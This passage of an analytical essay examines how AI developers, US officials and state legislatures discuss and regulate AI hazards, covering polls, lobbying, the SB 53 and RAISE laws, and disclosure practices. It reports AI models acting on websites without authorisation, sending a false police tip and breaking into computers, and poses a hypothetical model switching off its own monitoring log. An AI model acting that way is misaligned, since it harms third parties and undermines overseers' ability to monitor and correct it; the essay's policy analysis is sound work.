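David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has attacked the plan on three grounds, the first being that the fear is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), where he also argues that safety is the developers' job. His claim that the fear is exaggerated is the nearest thing to denial in the current debate, and it comes from the government's side.

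He also asked why a company that wants to slow down needs anybody's permission (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply, and that a developer that slows down alone may hand its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's behaviour partly supports both positions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that the company has adopted its own waiting period before a new model can help to improve the next, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. So a company can act alone, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require of everyone.

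Sacks's third charge is regulatory capture, which Yann LeCun also alleged in 2025. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same whatever a company earns. In a hypothetical example, a $10 million compliance bill would take 20 per cent of revenue at a firm earning $50 million a year, but 0.02 per cent at one earning $50 billion. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a more specific complaint, that one proposed safety rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading models use about 10²⁷, so the rule would also cover models trained with about a hundredth as much computing.

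The complaint about cost is sound even if Amodei is sincere. Philip Morris had a similar motive when it supported tobacco regulation in 2009. But legislators can exempt small companies. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exemptions also carry a risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

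The warnings have brought Anthropic few favours in Washington, which makes it harder to believe that they are only a tactic for winning friendly rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside his own company. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement of 30 November, so shareholders evidently did not expect the limits to cost the company much, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

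### What the companies have done

Political donations are a useful check on public statements because they cost money. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's memo about limits fifteen months later. One of the first politicians it targeted was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill. By February 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into groups that support state politicians friendly to the industry. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

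Brockman could say that he favours one national standard over fifty different state laws, which is also Leading the Future's stated position. His donations were his own, not OpenAI's. Still, a large share of the early money came from people who wanted less regulation than the companies' most prominent warnings seem to warrant. Altman's position has also changed. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

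Anthropic has also backed away from safety commitments at times. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments first published in 2023, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if the right safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing in effect that stopping on its own would not help if others carried on. It now makes a similar argument for a law.

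The companies' record on disclosing incidents is mixed. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described how its Claude models had acted on real websites without authorisation. In July one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. Fortune reported that Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic then suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. The company volunteered embarrassing information, but its monitoring had missed the tip for weeks, which delayed disclosure.

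OpenAI faces a more serious accusation. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that senior people at OpenAI had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company. Some months after staff raised them, its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, OpenAI was warning the public about AI in general while neglecting a particular hazard that its own staff had identified. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered an earlier open letter in which current and former staff made a similar complaint. More recently, according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have come to believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can't be safely released.

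General warnings are also easier to make than specific ones. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that doesn't identify what any particular model did. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, because shareholders can sue over a risk it left out.

Beyond the few AI developers that make headlines, many large companies acknowledge no AI risk in their public documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked each document for 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted a statement as acknowledging a risk if the company recognised that the risk existed or was relevant,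 even if it described no response. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 per cent acknowledged none, plus or minus eight percentage points.

Most of these companies use AI rather than build it. Among those in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Saeri and colleagues also compared the documents with the judgements of 272 experts. Several of the dangers that the experts rated most severe, such as developers racing each other at the expense of safety, appeared in almost no company's documents.

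The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that warn most, because neither was publicly traded in December 2025. Leaving a risk out of an annual report also isn't the same as denying it, since a company may be managing the risk without writing about it. But the gap suggests that an executive's essay or social media post is a poor guide to what the industry puts in formal documents, which investors and regulators could hold a company to.

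### What the polls asked

Americans have little confidence in the people who run AI companies. The table paraphrases questions from two national surveys, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The research centre AP-NORC conducted the second survey.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
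| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| | Which of four options comes closest to what American AI companies should do? | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
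| | Could future AI threaten human survival? | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Harm 53%, good 34% |
| AP-NORC, 8 October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The trust question asked about AI leaders as a group, so it can't show whether people trust leaders who give warnings more than those who don't. The question about safety standards mentioned one drawback, slower development, but not others that might have reduced support, such as higher prices or losing ground to China. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

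A third survey, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Three pollsters asked different questions and got similar results, so the general finding is fairly secure. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

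Public opinion of AI was already negative before the warnings of autumn 2026. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, and was 53 per cent in September. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025.

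Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. Gioino reports that trust has since fallen, and that nearly half of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, many more than a year earlier.

### Do the warnings cause the distrust?

Some critics say the developers' warnings frighten people. Gioino, who compares AI with air travel, describes an Anthropic television advertisement that opened on a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks viewers remembered the dystopia and forgot which company was promising to prevent it. Other critics, including AlgorithmWatch, say talk of extinction benefits the companies by distracting people from harm AI is already doing,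 such as discrimination and surveillance.

Amodei rejects the first charge. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he calls the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes go back decades. He says people suspect that companies and governments are always looking for a new way to cheat them, and a cheerful advertising campaign won't change that. He thinks the fairest criticism is that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Most people now think the claim that AI will cure cancer is deceptive, he says, so the companies will have to actually cure it.

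The best experimental evidence on the distraction argument comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in all, they showed participants news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harm such as bias, or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harm, which concerned participants more in any case. Quinnipiac's September survey fits this result, with 52 per cent more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

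So the distraction argument fails as a claim about public opinion, at least in the short run. It could still be right about journalists or legislators, who have limited time. The same experiment partly supports the other criticism, because warnings did increase fear of what they warned about. But people can become more afraid of AI without distrusting the company that raised the alarm, and can even become more inclined to believe it, much as happened in the vaccine experiments. Hoes and Gilardi tested the content of a message, not the reputation of whoever delivered it. Researchers could test the role of reputation by attributing the same warning to an AI company for one group and to an independent scientist for another.

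Polls give mixed support to the theory that warnings frighten people. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's measure of concern jumped that year, but millions of people were also trying a system like ChatGPT for the first time after its release in November 2022, so the jump has at least two plausible causes. Over the next two years, the warnings continued while Gallup's measure of trust rose. Between March and September 2026, Americans heard about the Hugging Face attack and heard several chief executives call for a slowdown, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly changed.

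Decent evidence supports Amodei's claim about older distrust. According to Pew, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019, before most people had heard of Anthropic or OpenAI. Concern also varies widely between countries. In 2025 about half of Americans and Italians told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. People in all three countries can read the same essays by AI chief executives, so local factors must matter more. The warnings may still do damage, but they can't be the main reason for the distrust.

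His other explanation, that AI has not delivered its benefits, is less convincing on its own. Use of AI keeps rising, so many people must already find it useful, yet they distrust it. Social media was also heavily used and little trusted. People may judge the help they get from a chatbot separately from what they think AI will do to their jobs. Curing a disease would probably help the industry's reputation, but it wouldn't reassure a truck driver who expects to lose his living to a self-driving truck, as one man from Minnesota told AP he did.

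Amodei also has an interest in concluding that his own statements aren't to blame, and his rivals have an interest in blaming them.

### What governments have done

The federal government's main response so far has been a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord contains no penalties but leaves room for later laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the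 companies for accepting responsibility.

Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that the agreement could weaken support for strict laws, especially since nearly all the leading American developers signed it. Polls don't yet show this effect, since 67 per cent of adults told AP-NORC shortly afterwards that they disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Trump says a slowdown would help China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down proposals for joint safety work soon after a summit with President Xi Jinping. The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Hassabis endorsed the idea.

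On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the company that had warned most about AI's hazards, withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the government now runs a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. It is unclear whether Anthropic's warnings led to this treatment, because officials had reasons to worry about the models' hacking ability whatever the company said, and they also asked OpenAI to limit a release.

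States have gone further than Congress. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that drew on the report by Bommasani and colleagues. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each. Anthropic supported the bill. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

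These laws mostly require what the leading developers had already said they would do, so they look more like proportionate regulation than backlash. The industry's candour probably made the laws easier to write, since legislators could copy the companies' own frameworks. It also makes them milder than those a legislature might have written from scratch.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year halt to such regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Strong public concern has not been enough to produce a federal law, as in the American response to climate change.

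The firmest resistance to AI has come from local governments opposed to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run the models. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year pause on applications to build them, and the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon. Data Center Watch, a research project tracking such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. By the autumn of 2026 data centres had become an issue in major election races, according to AP, while Trump continued to support building them quickly.

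Residents who fight data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy over who the developer is, and few mention recursive self-improvement. Warnings about catastrophe did not start these disputes, and more reassurance from chief executives would probably not end them, because the people living next to a data centre bear its burdens and get few of its benefits. Secrecy seems to make the disputes worse. In Tucson, officials had signed confidentiality agreements that kept the intended user's name from the public, which is similar to Harvard's vague notice about its laboratory in Cambridge.

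## How should AI developers discuss hazards in the light of these cases?

AI developers should say exactly what they have tested and what they still don't know, and let outsiders check both. The main benefit is that an accident or a leaked memo does less damage to a company whose public statements were already accurate. This openness probably won't make developers popular or spare them regulation.

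### Five practices, from best to worst supported

The best-supported practice is to avoid public statements that the company's own documents contradict. Juries ruled against cigarette, asbestos and social media companies after reading their internal documents, and in Los Angeles punitive damages doubled what Meta and Google had to pay. Developers can have the staff who ran a test check every public statement about it. However, the evidence concerns lawsuits rather than bans, and in cases against all three industries, jurors also blamed the products for injuries.

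Fairly good evidence also supports stating uncertainty instead of claiming safety. Monsanto and the British ministers who vouched for beef would have done better to say "we found no sign of this in our tests" than "it is safe". In experiments, giving a numerical range barely reduced people's trust in a figure or its source, though none of the figures came from a company describing its own product.

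Outside assessors help most when they have some power. In Slovic's study, trust in a nuclear plant rose most when a local board could close it, and Biogen got its building in Cambridge after accepting inspections. Neither case isolates the effect of outside assessment, so the evidence for this claim is moderate. An assessor that the developer pays and can silence is unlikely to have the same effect.

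The evidence for publishing bad news before others do is weaker than people often assume. In experiments, disclosing a problem first raised trust only slightly, and it may not help when the problem is moral. The American reactor studies are more encouraging, since the published study caused little controversy for years, while the withheld one came to be seen as proof of a cover-up.

Companies probably lose trust when they lobby against rules they have publicly requested, because the lobbying makes their earlier warnings look insincere, but nobody has tested this directly. Brookings contrasts Altman's 2023 call for regulation with his later reversal, and advises industry leaders to be open about problems to protect their own credibility. The executives who signed the White House accord, several of whom had endorsed a slowdown weeks earlier, backed what WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next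 Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as self-regulation over government oversight. A company can have good reasons to oppose a badly drafted bill, but it should then publish the clause it objects to and the wording it would accept.

### Two statements about one test

Suppose a developer runs 200 tests of a new model, and in three of them the model switches off a log that staff use to monitor it. Nobody knows whether this is a quirk of the test or something the model would do for customers. The company could dismiss the result:

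> Our new model is safe. Testing turned up a few odd results, but they came from an artificial set-up and have no bearing on how customers will use it.

Or it could be candid:

> In 3 of 200 test runs, our new model switched off a log we use to monitor it. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4 per cent, and we don't know whether this would happen in ordinary use. For now, the model cannot change its own logs. An outside team is repeating the test, and we will publish its findings by 1 March, whatever they are.

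| | The hazard proves real | The hazard proves false |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissive** | The company saw a warning and called it meaningless. Lawyers read the statement aloud next to the test record, and a technical fault looks like dishonesty. | The company looks right and has lost no sales. But it claimed to know something it had only guessed, and its staff may learn that guessing works. |
| **Candid** | Customers knew about the problem, and the company had already limited it. Critics ask why it released the model at all, and lawyers can prove that it knew. | The company looks overcautious and may have lost customers to a rival. The published retest lets it withdraw the warning without embarrassment. |

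The candid statement still carries risks if the hazard is real. Its most useful part is the promise to retest by a fixed date, because the results could end the alarm.

Dismissal may also pay on average. Say there is a 20 per cent chance that the hazard is real and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that anyone finds the test record (both numbers are invented). The company then pays for its dismissal in

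0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent

of cases, so exposure would have to cost it more than ten times what candour costs in lost sales. Disclosure rules and outside testing change that calculation by making exposure more likely.

### What the California report recommends

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that developers should disclose what they know about their models, because they know them best, and that other people should be able to check what they disclose.

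Bommasani and colleagues' report discusses disclosure of training data sources, safety practices, security, testing before release and how people use the models afterwards. It cites a 2024 index that scored the main developers' openness out of 100. The average score was 47 for openness about risks, 31 for measures against them and 15 for effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure to private reports, because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harm before officials do.

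Bommasani and colleagues want independent researchers to test models. Some companies' terms of use let them ban or even sue people who look for safety flaws, so the group proposes a "safe harbour" to protect researchers acting in the public interest. Developers should say how much time and access outside testers had, who paid them and whether they were free to publish.

They suggest protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law, such as a company releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. They also raise the option of covering contractors, though they note that this would cost companies more.

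Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and energy as examples because companies in both industries had studied the harm themselves. They conclude from the tobacco case that disclosure isn't enough, since companies can drown out accurate public evidence. They also conclude from the energy case that models can predict a harm before anyone observes it, and that outsiders should check what a company does with such predictions.

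The energy example is weaker than it looks because independent scientists forecast warming as well as Exxon did, and governments mostly failed to act on their work. DuPont's PFOA is a closer parallel to AI, because few outsiders were testing for it, just as few can test an unreleased model. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that openness would benefit companies by sparing them lawsuits. This is doubtful for the cigarette makers, which probably gained more from delay than they paid in lawsuits.

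There is better evidence that compulsory disclosure changes what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers once they had to report them. Emissions are much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive, so AI disclosure may work less well.

### The laws in California and New York

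Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations. The bill's main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original New York bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

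Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision, or the model escaping control. The table uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the amendments to compare the duties of large developers.

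| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish how the company "approaches" ten subjects, and follow it | Publish "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten, and follow it |
| Report with each new model | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role | The same |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | The same |
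| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Registration | None | A statement naming the company's main owners, which it must renew every two years |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks | No section on them |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

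In both states, the rule that applies most directly to denial forbids a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The dismissive statement above could break this rule if the switched-off log pointed to a catastrophic risk. The rule also covers exaggeration, so a company that invented a danger to make its model sound powerful could also break it.

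The duty to report incidents generally applies only if somebody dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk comes true, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't qualify. The public can't request the reports and will see only anonymised yearly summaries. There are good security reasons for this, but nobody can use those summaries to judge an individual company's honesty.

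The fines are small. The smallest company that counts as a large developer would have annual revenue of just over $500 million, and a $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of that. Most of the deterrence will have to come from bad publicity and lawsuits.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) objects that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. The history of tobacco supports that objection, because the Brown & Williamson papers came from a paralegal at an outside law firm, and SB 53's new protections would not cover somebody in his position. They also cover only reports to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, not to newspapers. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover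 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. In September 2026 California added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. In *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up to the California report, Ziosi (2026) still sees a need for stronger outside evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to self-improving AI.

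### When is a call for more evidence honest?

Companies that want to avoid regulation often ask for more research first, but so do careful scientists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for strong evidence about AI may never get it, because developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened.

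Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may make (such as a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which govern how it works (such as the duty to print nutrition facts). They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and judged in February 2025 that the United States had fully met only one, a government AI institute. SB 53 now meets several of the others in California, at least in part.

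They also print quotations about tobacco, climate change and AI without naming the speakers, and ask readers to guess which subject each one is about. But similar wording is poor evidence of similar motives. People who said there was little evidence that mobile phones or GM food were harmful sounded much the same, and they were largely right.

Casper and colleagues compare the burden of process rules to some extra paperwork, but the best reply is that such rules can become expensive. In Europe, compulsory assessments helped make GM crops too expensive for all but the largest companies to develop. European governments could also refuse a crop, so the system went beyond process rules, but the assessments alone were a heavy burden.

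In practice the two sides are fairly close. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues called for strong evidence before governments commit to drastic policies. Casper and colleagues criticise that article, partly because five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues still want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. But they accept that waiting could leave society unprepared, and they recommend disclosure so that evidence builds up. Substantive limits such as Amodei's proposed waiting period are harder to agree on, because more disclosure won't settle how much evidence is enough to justify them.

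A developer that sincerely wants more evidence can say what result would change its mind and give independent researchers the access they need to look for it. The cigarette companies instead paid for research that was unlikely to settle the question.

### What candour could cost

Frank warnings can bring stricter rules than a hazard justifies, as the biologists found in Cambridge. The best protection is a procedure for relaxing the rules, like the one in the biologists' federal guidelines. SB 53 has a limited version of this procedure. Every year from January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to change which models and companies the law covers, but it need not address whether the law's duties are still necessary. When developers ask for a limit, they could help by saying what test result would justify lifting it. They can't do that for a general warning about extinction, because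 no single test could disprove it.

Warnings about a product's dangers can also advertise its power. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, describes a cynical reading in which AI leaders stress or exaggerate risks so that regulators will turn to them for guidance, which would give the companies more control over their own oversight. Outsiders can't read motives, but they can ask whether a warning could hurt the company's business and whether anyone can check it. A company that reports that its model switched off its log in 3 of 200 runs could lose a customer, and another laboratory can repeat the test, whereas a warning that AI could end humanity puts little business at risk and is impossible to verify this year.

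Sacks's complaint that safety rules favour large firms applies less to California and New York, which put most duties on the largest developers. New York also makes them pay for the office that supervises them. The influence of industry expertise is harder to limit. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on *Trust but Verify* has joined OpenAI. Neither move shows any sign of impropriety, but a state that depends on a small pool of experts needs some evaluators of its own.

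Lawyers raise the most practical objection. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Knowledge of a design flaw did count against Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about a Pinto car that burst into flames after a collision. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in 1981, partly because Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable.

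Staying silent about hazards also carries legal risk, because the court in Clarence Borel's asbestos case held manufacturers responsible for knowing what an expert would know, whatever their own files contained. A public warning can help a company in court, as the labels on cigarette packs helped tobacco companies. Casper and colleagues would make documentation compulsory, so that a careful company is no longer the only one with extensive records for lawyers to search.

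Legislators could keep incident reports out of lawsuits for damages, as in aviation. SB 53 has no such rule. Adding one would encourage franker reports but take evidence away from injured people, so it makes more sense for near misses than for accidents that hurt somebody.
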